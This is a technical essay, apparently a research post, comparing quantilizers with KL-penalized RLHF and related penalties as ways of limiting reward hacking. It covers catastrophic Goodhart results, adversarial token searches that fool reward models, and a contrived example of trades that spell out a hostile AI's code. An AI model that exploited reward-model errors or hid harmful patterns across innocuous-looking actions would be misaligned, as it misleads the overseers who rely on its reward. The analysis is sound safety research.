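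The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.40 nats for $n = 10$. Many papers had used this expression as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most always choose the better one, so its divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula keeps growing with $n$. The formula is accurate when every output is very improbable and $n$ is small enough that the same output is seldom sampled twice. The report's example has large groups of tied answers, so best-of-10 has a divergence of 0.89 nats. Mroueh extends the bound to Rényi divergences of all orders, and his bound rises with the order toward $\log n$, the limit set by the cap.

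Best-of-n is less efficient than a quantilizer with the same cap, because its cutoff is gradual. With $n = 10$, it multiplies the probability of an output near the 90th percentile by about 3.9, and the factor approaches 10 only at the very top. It has a 35 percent chance of drawing no samples from the top tenth. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n beats a fresh reference sample with probability at most $n/(n+1)$, or 91 percent for $n = 10$. A 0.1-quantilizer beats one 95 percent of the time when scores don't tie.

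Mroueh also proves that, for bounded rewards, best-of-n and the KL-limited policy converge as the allowed divergence grows, if $n$ grows to match. The difference between them can still matter for mild optimization, which is supposed to stop well short of the extremely strong optimization where they converge. The proof's bound on their distance grows exponentially with the range of the rewards divided by β. In the example, the bound is about 2,200 nats even after centering the rewards. The actual distance is about 1 nat, with one policy choosing exploits 1 percent of the time and the other 43 percent.

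### Conditioning on a hard or a soft event

Korbak and colleagues show that the tilted policy can be read as a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, and the evidence is that the output is "optimal" in a loose sense. Subtracting a constant from the rewards so that none is above zero doesn't change the tilted policy, and it lets us treat $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the probability that an output $y$ counts as optimal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $y$ given that it counts as optimal is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so the posterior is the tilted policy.

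A quantilizer fits the same scheme with a different event, which is that the output scores at or above a threshold. For any given output, this event has probability 1 or 0. As long as the threshold doesn't split a group of ties, the reference policy conditioned on this event is exactly a quantilizer, with $q$ equal to the probability that an output from the reference policy meets the threshold.

We can imitate either policy by drawing from the reference policy until we accept an output. For the 0.1-quantilizer, we accept only outputs in the top tenth, which takes ten draws on average. For the tilted policy, we accept every exploit, a good answer with probability 0.24 percent and an ordinary one with probability 0.12 percent, which takes 429 draws on average. In both cases the expected number of draws equals the largest likelihood ratio, so the quantilizer's cap on that ratio also caps the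 expected number of draws.

Korbak and colleagues also mention hard events. For example, a dialogue system might have to avoid curse words but otherwise behave as before. The right target sets the probability of any text with a curse word to zero and rescales the rest, so all remaining texts have the same likelihood ratio relative to the original model. This target has the same form as a quantilizer, though its purpose is to filter out unwanted text.

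They prefer the inference view for a reason that has little to do with Goodhart's law. Maximizing a reward with no penalty pushes a language model toward a single output, and they argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect. They concede that someone who asks for a translation or a summary may want only the best one, but reply that a full distribution still lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. So on their account the tilted policy is the goal, whereas a mild optimizer stays close to the base distribution as a precaution.

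Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the inference view gives little guidance on settings such as β. Quantilizer theory offers more guidance, because Demski and Garrabrant's method provides a value for $q$.

Benjamin Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for the 2025 round of AI Safety Camp, connects the two events with a single formula. "Soft optimization" is another name for mild optimization. Kolb describes the regularized objective in RLHF as a form of it, but one that people usually don't consider promising and that he wants to improve on. He suggests making the probability that an output counts as optimal follow an S-shaped curve. With $t$ for the threshold and $s$ for the softness of the cutoff, it is

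$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r - t}{s}\right) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r-t)/s}}$$

As $s$ shrinks to zero, the curve becomes a step at the threshold, and conditioning on it gives a quantilizer. If $t$ rises far above every reward, all the rewards fall on the lower end of the curve, where it is almost exactly a constant times $e^{r/s}$. The constant cancels in normalization, which leaves exponential tilting with β equal to $s$.

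Kolb notes that using the S-shaped curve amounts to smoothly capping the reward at the threshold, which suggests simply capping the reward in ordinary RLHF. If we cap the proxy reward in the example at 1, so that exploits score the same as good answers, and set β to 0.2, the KL-penalized policy gives good answers 93 percent of the time and exploits 0.9 percent of the time, with a divergence of 1.96 nats. However, we would still need a way to choose the cap, and a single cap for all prompts would correspond to very different values of $q$ on easy and hard ones.

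Kolb also points out that conditioning on a good outcome makes an agent reckless when the outcome depends partly on luck. Most people who become rich overnight bought a lottery ticket, so an agent that imitates them will buy tickets. Language models mostly avoid this problem when they write a single answer, and Taylor's quantilizer avoids it by ranking actions by expected utility. Kolb proposed testing the idea on modified reinforcement-learning tasks or on small language models, with ordinary RLHF as the baseline for the language models. The proposal contains no experimental results, so the formula connects the two designs but is not evidence about which works better.

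### A quantilizer as an optimizer with a few bits

We can also compare the designs by how much information the optimizer contributes. By one argument, a $q$-quantilizer does about as well as a perfect optimizer that can send only $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is about 3.3 bits for $q = 0.1$ and 20 bits for $q = 10^{-6}$.

The first half of the argument shows that the limited optimizer does at least as well. In a long, fixed list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, roughly one in every $1/q$ entries belongs to the top fraction $q$, so the optimizer can expect to find one within about the first $1/q$ entries. Specifying that entry takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits for its position, plus a constant number of bits to describe the list.

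To show that the quantilizer does at least as well, suppose that the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, so that a strategy with an $n$-bit description has a probability of about $2^{-n}$ or more. A quantilizer with $q$ a little below $2^{-n}$ then picks only strategies at least as good as the best one that $n$ bits can describe.

The argument compares how well a quantilizer and an optimizer with restricted output score, not how risky they are, so it isn't enough reason to give up on quantilizers. Some people think it is, because safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and mostly found the idea unsatisfying. An optimizer that picks the best of ten reference samples sends 3.3 bits, and this is just best-of-10. It chooses an exploit only when one of the ten samples is an exploit. An optimizer that can describe strategies in its own words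 may name the same exploit every time. The second half of the argument depends on the assumption that anything short to describe is also fairly common, which would remove this difference. Human behavior isn't like that. "Crash the market" is a short description of something that traders almost never do.

KL divergence can also be expressed in bits, since one nat is about 1.44 bits. It measures an average over outputs, while a quantilizer limits the maximum for any output. In the example, the quantilizer uses 3.3 bits on every output, and the tilted policy averages 3.3 bits but uses 8.7 on each exploit. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats for cheerful text is about 14 bits, the same as for a quantilizer with $q$ near 1/22,000.

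### A rule for choosing and a term in training

In their original forms, quantilization and RLHF also differ in when they optimize. A quantilizer ranks its options every time it acts, so it needs the utility function and the base distribution at that moment. RLHF uses the reward model, the reference policy and β during training, and the finished model generates text without them.

The tilted policy therefore describes the target of RLHF better than its result. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes PPO, the algorithm that classical RLHF often uses, as one approximate optimizer of the penalized objective, and lists several sources of error, including the fitting of the reward model and the assignment of credit to individual choices. Korbak and colleagues add that the network may not be able to represent the target distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, whose main result concerns heavy-tailed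 reward errors, also notes that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training. The penalty is also an average over training prompts, so the objective does not specify how close the model must stay to the reference policy on kinds of prompts absent from training.

The model's own reasoning also need not include anything like the KL penalty. Suppose a model plans by writing out several options, estimating how well each would work and taking the best. If the reference policy already reasoned this way, the penalty does nothing to discourage it, because such text is probable under the reference policy. The model would then maximize over the plans it thinks of, even though its policy has a low KL divergence from the reference. A quantilizer over whole plans would instead choose at random among the good ones, and this randomness provides the protection. The probability distribution is therefore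 essential to a quantilizer, whereas Korbak and colleagues complain that reinforcement learning treats a language model as "a decision rule represented as a probability distribution out of convenience."

The difference comes from how people have used the two formulas, since either can serve as a training target or as a rule for choosing outputs. Rejection sampling applies exponential tilting when an output is chosen and needs no training, while Carey trained networks to behave like quantilizers. Best-of-n is usually a rule for choosing outputs, but Beirami and colleagues note that Meta also used its outputs as training examples for the Llama 2 language models. Korbak and colleagues separate two decisions that developers make, first which distribution they want and then how to approximate it. The choice between a cap on the largest ratio and a limit on the average belongs to the first decision.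 A quantilizer that exists only as a training target has a better target distribution than a KL-penalized policy, but both depend on how well the training worked.

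## Does the KL penalty bound the harm from an error in the reward?

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of its base distribution, whatever the harm is. A limit on KL divergence guarantees no such multiple. It bounds some kinds of harm, but the bound depends on how bad and how rare the worst outcomes are under the reference policy, which designers seldom know.

### A large harm at a small divergence

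Suppose one kind of output does a million units of harm and the reference policy produces it one time in a million, so that its expected harm is 1. A new policy produces it 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The expected harm is now 10,000, and the divergence is

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} \;+\; 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \;\approx\; 0.092 - 0.010 \;=\; 0.082 \text{ nats}$$

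A quantilizer with a divergence of 0.082 nats has $q = 0.92$, so it can raise any expected harm by at most about 9 percent.

The divergence is small because the logarithm of a 10,000-fold increase is only 9.2, and multiplying it by the output's new probability of 1 percent gives 0.09 nats. For the same reason, it hardly helps if the harmful output is rarer to begin with. Making it a thousand times rarer under the reference policy adds only 0.07 nats to the divergence from raising it to 1 percent.

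| Probability under the reference policy | Growth in expected harm if it rises to 1% | KL divergence (nats) | Largest growth under a quantilizer with that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 10 times | 0.014 | 1.4% |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 times | 0.082 | 8.6% |
| 1 in a billion | 10 million times | 0.151 | 16% |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 billion times | 0.220 | 25% |

At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues set for cheerful text, a policy could produce the one-in-a-million output 76 percent of the time.

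A small divergence allows this change, but the proxy reward also has to favor the harmful output, though not by much. If all other outputs have the same score, exponential tilting raises the harmful output's probability from one in a million to 1 percent when it scores 9.2β higher, which is 0.92 points at β = 0.1. If the other outputs' scores vary, the highest-scoring ones also gain probability, so the harmful output needs a larger advantage.

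### What a KL limit does guarantee

The identity that gave the optimal policy in the previous section also gives a bound on harm. Replace the reward with a cost $c$, and β with $1/\lambda$ for any positive number $\lambda$. The last divergence in the identity is never negative, so dropping it leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\lambda c}\right]\right) \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0$$

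This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Here $\lambda$ is a free parameter, unrelated to the training coefficient, and the value that minimizes the right side gives the best bound.

The second term averages $e^{\lambda c}$ over the reference policy's outputs. That average is finite for some $\lambda$ only if the cost is light-tailed, meaning that large costs become rare at least exponentially fast. If the cost has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference policy, the best $\lambda$ shows that a policy within $K$ nats of the reference can raise the average cost by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. That is 0.41 standard deviations for 0.082 nats and 4.5 for 10 nats.

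So the KL penalty protects against harms that vary in an ordinary way, such as answers that are somewhat too long or somewhat rude. It protects much less against rare disasters, even when the inequality applies. The one-in-a-million harm is light-tailed in the technical sense because it cannot exceed a million units. The best $\lambda$ then gives a bound of 10,000, and the example policy does exactly that much harm, so no tighter bound is possible under the same KL limit.

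Taylor's theorem also requires less information to use. A designer has to believe only that ordinary behavior is acceptably safe on average, whereas the Donsker–Varadhan bound requires a view about the whole distribution of harm, especially the worst outcomes.

### A cap that comes from bounded rewards

If the proxy reward has a bounded range, the KL penalty limits how much more probable any output can become, as a quantilizer does. Let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Tilting multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ divided by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, so no output can become more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as probable. The optimal policy therefore satisfies Taylor's cost constraint with $q = e^{-R/\beta}$ for every kind of harm.

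This cap is useful only if β is a sizable fraction of the reward's range, $R$. To match the cap of a 0.1-quantilizer, β must be about $0.43R$. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 or 0.03 for rewards with a variance of 1, which must have a range of at least 2. The cap is then at least $e^{20}$, or 485 million, at β = 0.1 and at least about $10^{29}$ at β = 0.03. A cap of 485 million does not restrict behavior that the reference policy shows more often than once in 485 million outputs, because multiplying that probability by the cap gives more than 1. It does restrict single long texts, whose probabilities are far smaller, but a kind of bad behavior usually includes an enormous number of texts.

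Ziegler's coefficients come from one early project, and a different reward scale would change the arithmetic. But the cap depends on the ratio of β to the reward's range, and for the cap to be meaningful, β must be roughly half that range.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso write the proxy reward $U$ as the true reward $V$ plus an error $X$. They study heavy-tailed errors, for which no $\lambda$ makes the Donsker–Varadhan bound finite.

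Their first theorem shows that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, another distribution can have an average as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original as small as you like. To construct it, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the chance of exceeding $t$ to $c/t$ for some constant $c$, keeping the relative probabilities on each side of $t$ the same. Outcomes above the threshold are worth at least $t$, so they add about $c$ or more to the average. The divergence is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of one over the original chance of exceeding $t$. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence falls toward zero as the threshold rises.

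The table shows this for $c = 10$. The chance of exceeding $t$ under the reference is $1/t^3$ in the power-law column and $e^{-t}$ in the exponential column. The construction raises the average by about 15 in the power-law case and 10 in the exponential case.

| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
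| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000004 | 10.0 |

With the power law, the same gain needs less divergence as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme, so the penalized objective has no maximum however large β is. Another theorem extends the result to language models. A language model generates text only by appending tokens, and the reward depends on the finished text, so every reweighting of the possible texts corresponds to some policy.

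The effect on the true reward follows from Kwa and colleagues' second theorem, which is close to the Donsker–Varadhan bound. If a quantity is light-tailed under the reference policy, a small KL divergence from that policy can raise its average only slightly. So if the true reward is light-tailed but the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an enormous proxy reward, almost no divergence, and a true reward no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

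The name overstates the result. Under the theorem, training loses its whole benefit, but the model may be no worse than it was before. For the true reward to fall a long way at a tiny divergence, it would also need extremely low values, meaning rare disasters like the one-in-a-million harm. The theorem on heavy-tailed errors is therefore about losing the benefits of optimization, which is a separate problem from the harms in the 0.08-nat example.

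They also prove a favorable result. If $X$ and $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β shrinks to zero. The last step of the printed proof is hard to follow, but there is a short argument. Since $U = X + V$, we have $e^{U/\beta} = e^{X/\beta}e^{V/\beta}$. Because $X$ and $V$ are independent, tilting by $U$ changes the distribution of $V$ exactly as tilting by $V$ alone would. The errors also get larger, but this doesn't affect the distribution of $V$.

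In this case, the true reward keeps improving as the KL penalty gets weaker, so the penalty isn't preventing any harm. It only determines how much the true reward improves, although some people cite this case as one where the penalty works.

### A quantilizer can also lose the benefit

Kwa and colleagues show that the problem can also occur without a KL penalty, when outputs are selected by conditioning on a proxy reward above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. They assume that the error is independent of the true reward. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the true reward's, the average true reward of the selected outputs falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, the average true reward rises without limit instead.

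For example, suppose the true reward has a standard normal distribution and the error has the power-law tail from the table. The top thousandth of outputs by proxy reward then have an average true reward of about 0.3, compared with 3.4 if there were no errors. The top millionth average only 0.03, because nearly all of their high scores come from huge errors.

A quantilizer with a very small $q$ would therefore be useless here, like the KL-penalized policy, but its cap on harm would still hold. That cap is the quantilizer's advantage in the heavy-tailed case. A designer who wants useful results still needs a better reward or a larger $q$.

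### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models that had done reasonably well on a standard benchmark, Starling 7B-alpha and a small OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy.

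The small model's scores on random tokens were roughly normal, and so were Starling's scores on Llama's text. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavy tail. One outlier could suggest they did, but another estimate was consistent with a light tail.

Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method developed for attacking chatbots. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. Its log-probability under the reference policy was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.4 nats from the reference policy and gain only about 0.019 points. (The paper reports a gain of 0.0257, which doesn't match its own numbers.) The sequence was so improbable under the reference policy that the small gain would not justify the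 divergence.

They conclude that these reward models are probably light-tailed, with several caveats.

- The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. A stronger search might find worse exploits.
- A light-tailed proxy reward suggests that its errors are light-tailed, but does not prove it.
- A reward over a finite set of texts always has a maximum, so no language reward model is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. What matters is whether its scores behave as if they were, up to very large values.
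- The policies in the first theorem are not the only ones with a high penalized reward. They think it more likely that the reward and the divergence both grow in training, which could leave room for true improvement.

The most important caveat is that the favorable theorem assumes the errors are independent of the true reward. If they are also light-tailed, the theorem rules out over-optimization, but earlier experiments had found over-optimization with reward models. Since the reward models looked light-tailed, the paper infers that their errors must depend on the true reward. Features that fool the reward model may also make an output worse.

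It is hard to replace independence with a weaker assumption. Their counterexample has errors that average zero at every level of true reward. When the true reward is between −1 and 1, the error has a variance of 4, and otherwise it is zero. An extreme score then almost always comes from an output of middling quality with a lucky error, because outputs of extreme quality are even rarer. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected outputs approaches 1 and stops there. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the conclusion is the same, since the average doesn't grow.)

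They are also pessimistic about target divergences when errors are heavy-tailed. In their toy model, training can change the quality of ordinary answers, the frequency of reward hacking and the severity of the hacks. Once a few extreme hacks supply most of the average score, ordinary quality adds very little to it, so under a fixed divergence, severe hacks raise the score more than good answers do. They offer this as a reason to expect trouble, not as a proof.

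### Limits closer to the quantilizer's cap

The Rényi divergences from the previous section connect the KL limit to the quantilizer's cap, and each order needs different information about the harm. For an order $a$ above 1, Hölder's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \;\le\; \left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[c^{\,a/(a-1)}\right]\right)^{(a-1)/a} e^{\frac{a-1}{a} D_a(\pi \| \pi_0)}$$

At order 2, the bound uses the average squared cost. As the order rises, the exponent on the cost falls toward 1 and the bound approaches Taylor's. The table shows the one-in-a-million example under limits of three orders, with the same budget of 0.082 nats.

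| Limit | What the bound needs to be finite under the reference policy | Largest expected harm allowed |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (order 1) | The average of $e^{\lambda c}$ for some $\lambda$ | 10,000 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | The average of $c^2$ | 294 |
| Quantilizer's cap (infinite order) | The average of $c$ | 1.09 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose limiting a Rényi divergence in RLHF instead of the KL divergence. They derive the best policy under such a limit. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring outputs, the policy has the form

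$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \;\propto\; \left(r(x,y) - t\right)_+^{1/(a-1)}$$

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero. Outputs that score below the threshold $t$ get no probability. Above it, the likelihood ratio grows as a power of the score. At order 2, an output 10 points above the threshold gets ten times the boost of one that is 1 point above it. Under exponential tilting with β = 1, the same difference in score gives a factor of about 8,100. As the order rises, the exponent shrinks toward zero, so every output above the threshold gets nearly the same boost and the policy becomes a quantilizer. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation with limiting extreme rewards, but truncation removes only low-scoring outputs. The slower growth above the threshold is what restrains the extreme ones.

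Their guarantee is about the proxy reward. They assume that the chance of a reward more than $x$ from its average falls at least as fast as $e^{-(x/K)^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$ and $K$. This allows some heavy tails, when $\theta$ is below 1, but not power laws. Under that assumption, limiting the Rényi divergence also limits how far the proxy reward can rise. This rules out an infinite proxy reward at a small divergence, but a policy with a modest proxy reward can still have a poor true reward. They prove a similar result for best-of-n, which is expected because best-of-n caps the likelihood ratio.

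They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with orders from 1 to 10 and β = 1. The reward model's scores looked light-tailed, so they created heavy tails by raising the scores to powers as high as 10. They used a stronger reward model, which played no part in training, as a stand-in for the true reward. With heavy tails, this model's scores rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but rose and leveled off at orders of 2 and above. However, the same β is a stronger penalty at a higher order, so some of the improvement may come from the stronger penalty alone.

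### Chi-squared penalties and pessimism

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also arrive at order 2, but for a different reason. They want a penalty that grows with the reward model's uncertainty, which leads them to the chi-squared divergence. Up to a constant, this is the average squared distance of the likelihood ratio from 1 under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence and the Rényi divergence of order 2 can each be computed from the other.

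A reward model fitted to comparisons between the reference policy's outputs has a small average squared error on such outputs, but training moves the policy to others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new policy is at most the square root of the product of the average squared error and the average squared likelihood ratio, both taken under the reference policy. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and the average squared ratio is 100, the average error under the new policy could be as large as 1. Chi-squared divergence therefore measures how much of the reward model's accuracy carries over to the new policy, while KL divergence does not.

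Subtracting this divergence from the reward is a form of pessimism. In reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, pessimism means choosing the policy that does best in the worst case consistent with the data. Pessimism lowers the value of outputs that the dataset barely covers, because their quality is uncertain.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a small change to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model, and aims at the same tilted policy as KL-penalized RLHF. Their method, χPO, replaces the log of the likelihood ratio in DPO's formula with the ratio plus its log. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the resulting policy makes no output more than about $1 + R/\beta$ times as probable as under the reference policy, up to a constant factor, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under a KL penalty. With a range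 of 2 and β = 0.1, these bounds are about 21 and 485 million. However, χPO restrains the policy more at the same β, so a fair comparison would tune each method separately.

They give an example with bounded rewards where tuning β doesn't fix DPO's failure. One safe action is worth 0.5. Two rare actions are worth 1 and 0, and a dataset of $n$ comparisons may well contain neither. The learner then can't tell which is which and may guess wrong. With 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.072, a wrong guess leads DPO to choose the worthless action half the time, while χPO chooses it about 0.4 percent of the time. A much larger β would keep DPO away from the worthless action, but would also keep it too close to the reference policy to do well. A more elaborate version of the example covers every value of β.

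The main theorem for χPO states that, given enough data, χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the comparison data cover well. DPO's guarantee, by contrast, needs the data to cover every policy DPO might choose. The χPO theorem assumes that people's choices follow a standard preference model with a bounded true reward, and that the network can represent the target policy. Its bound grows exponentially with the reward's range, and the best β depends on quantities that are unknown in advance.

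The first assumption matters most for the safety question. The "true reward" in the theorem is whatever reward generated the labels. If hurried labelers prefer flattery, flattery is part of that reward, and χPO will learn it correctly. This kind of pessimism protects against too little data, but not against labelers preferring the wrong responses.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) avoids this limitation by assuming only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the reference policy. Let the correlation be $\rho$, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. The proxy is then $\rho$ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it, and the remainder's average can move by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence. With the divergence written as $\chi^2$, this gives

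$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{gain in proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the correlation is 0.8, the divergence is 1 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this result, gives the matching penalty coefficient as the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The bound does not require independence and covers errors in human judgment, if someone can measure the true reward well enough to estimate the correlation. In the simulated environments of *Correlated Proxies*, a chi-squared penalty often led to a higher true reward than a KL penalty and was less sensitive to the choice of coefficient.

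### Does the bad case arise in deployed systems?

Defenders of the KL penalty can reply that deployed reward models are bounded or light-tailed, so catastrophic Goodhart is mostly a theoretical worry. The evidence partly supports them. Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Developers can also bound the reward themselves. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the raw score with a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that people would prefer the output to a reference output.

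This is a good answer to the theorem about infinite rewards, but it doesn't restore a quantilizer's guarantee. With a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the cap on the likelihood ratio is still about 22,000. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyzes a simple case in which the reference policy almost always gives a good output and the proxy reward mistakenly scores the rare bad ones higher. If bad outputs have a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy and a score advantage of 1, the proxy's average squared error on samples from that policy is only 0.004. Yet at β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces bad outputs 96 percent of the time.

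They conclude that developers should label outputs drawn from a distribution that covers the policies training might produce. The reference policy's outputs would rarely include a bad one, so labeling those would leave the error in place. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, the broader sampling reduced reward hacking, while relabeling ordinary outputs did not. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to be pessimistic and finds that the KL penalty is then unnecessary. If the reward is reliable for all the policies training might produce, limiting the distance from the reference policy matters much less.

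Tests on ordinary text may also miss exploits that appear under optimization pressure. Zhang and colleagues repeated an attack in which a policy searches for meaningless token patterns that a reward model scores highly. With a KL penalty, the reward distribution developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's scores eventually fell. Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 reduced both effects. Because the attack policy was built to find such patterns and ordinary RLHF is not, this is evidence that the weakness exists, but not that deployed training usually finds it.

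Finally, a light-tailed reward does not imply light-tailed harm. A reward model with normally distributed scores can still omit a rare, enormous harm, which is all the 0.08-nat example requires. Such harms may be limited in chat, but they are a greater concern for an agent that trades stocks, because financial returns are themselves heavy-tailed. As Kwa and colleagues point out, clipping that agent's reward would remove its incentive to care about very large gains and losses, so it would be indifferent between a large loss and ruin if both were past the clipping point.

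## What happens over long outputs, and when the reference policy is itself learned?

The comparison so far has treated an output as a single choice, but a language model writes one token at a time, and an agent that trades shares or writes software may take thousands of actions. A limit on how far a policy departs from the reference policy can apply to each step or to the whole sequence, and the difference can be very large.

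The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. So the likelihood ratio of a text is the product of the ratios of its tokens, while KL divergence, which averages a logarithm, adds up along the way:

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}_t\Big]$$

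Here $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence between the two policies' distributions over token $t$. Even if a rule keeps every token at most 1.1 times as probable as under the reference policy, a 500-token text can become $1.1^{500}$, or about $5 \times 10^{20}$, times as probable.

### Quantilizing one step at a time

Taylor illustrated the problem with two games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and wins that amount, and the base distribution makes every number equally likely. A 12.5 percent quantilizer that treats the games separately names a number above 0.875 in both. The base distribution produces such a pair only one time in 64, so if all the harm comes from these pairs, the quantilizer multiplies the expected harm by 64. A 12.5 percent quantilizer that ranks pairs of numbers picks at random among the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. These make up an eighth of all pairs,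 so it multiplies the expected harm by at most 8.

The separate quantilizers win more, 1.875 on average against 1.67, but only because they move further from the base distribution. To keep to a cap of 8 over both games, each would have to sample from the top 35 percent, and together they would win about 1.65 on average. With a hundred games instead of two, the cap for separate 12.5 percent quantilizers would be $8^{100}$.

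None of this matters if harm adds up from game to game, because each game's expected harm, and therefore the total, is then at most $1/q$ times its base value. Taylor's second example shows how that assumption can fail. An AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution is a coin flip, so no choice can become more than twice as probable. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the trades spell out the source code of a hostile AI, each trade looks ordinary and only the pattern is harmful. Coin flips would produce that pattern with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

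The example is contrived, and Taylor thought that quantilizing decisions separately is usually not dangerous. She left open which weaker assumption about harm would permit it while ruling out the trading case. One candidate is that harm depends only on the state of the world at each moment, in which case it is enough to cap how much more often the agent visits each state than the base policy does. In the trading example, though, the state would have to include the whole record so far, so the cap would again apply to entire sequences.

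### The penalty covers one output at a time

The RLHF penalty is much closer to the whole-sequence rule. Korbak and colleagues write the objective over complete texts. Developers compute the penalty for each token and add up the results, which by the formula above gives the same total. If the million trades were one output, a policy that always produced the hostile program would have a divergence of about 693,000 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be 69,000 points, which no ordinary reward could outweigh.

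A KL limit is still looser than a cap on how much more likely the policy can make any whole sequence. With a limit of 4.6 nats, a policy could write the hostile program about once in 150,000 runs, because KL is an average over runs and the other runs bring it down. A 0.01-quantilizer over whole sequences has the same limit on its divergence, but it could write the program with a probability of at most $100 \times 2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

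The KL penalty also protects only against patterns within a single output. If each minute's trade were a separate prompt, the objective would average 0.69 nats per prompt and contain no term for the pattern across prompts. The risk is smaller if training rewards each trade separately, because the model then has little reason to coordinate its trades. But for an agent that takes many actions, the protection depends heavily on where developers draw the boundary of an episode, and they may draw it for reasons unrelated to safety.

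When an episode gets a single bounded reward, the total divergence has a limit that does not depend on the episode's length. Copying the reference policy incurs no penalty, so the best policy's penalty can't exceed the extra reward it earns over the reference policy. If the reward is between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the divergence is at most 10 nats, whether the model writes 24 tokens or 10,000. If the reward accumulates with every action, as trading profits do, the limit grows with the length of the episode.

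Ten nats over 10,000 tokens is a thousandth of a nat per token, but this average is misleading because a policy can concentrate its departures from the reference policy on the few tokens that determine the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found a similar concentration in safety training, where the divergence between safety-trained models and their untrained counterparts lies mostly in the first few tokens of the output. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that training has little to change after those tokens because the original model would continue a refusal once it had begun. By contrast, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, reports high divergence throughout the response on safety prompts and low divergence on general prompts.

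### When the reference policy is a guess about people

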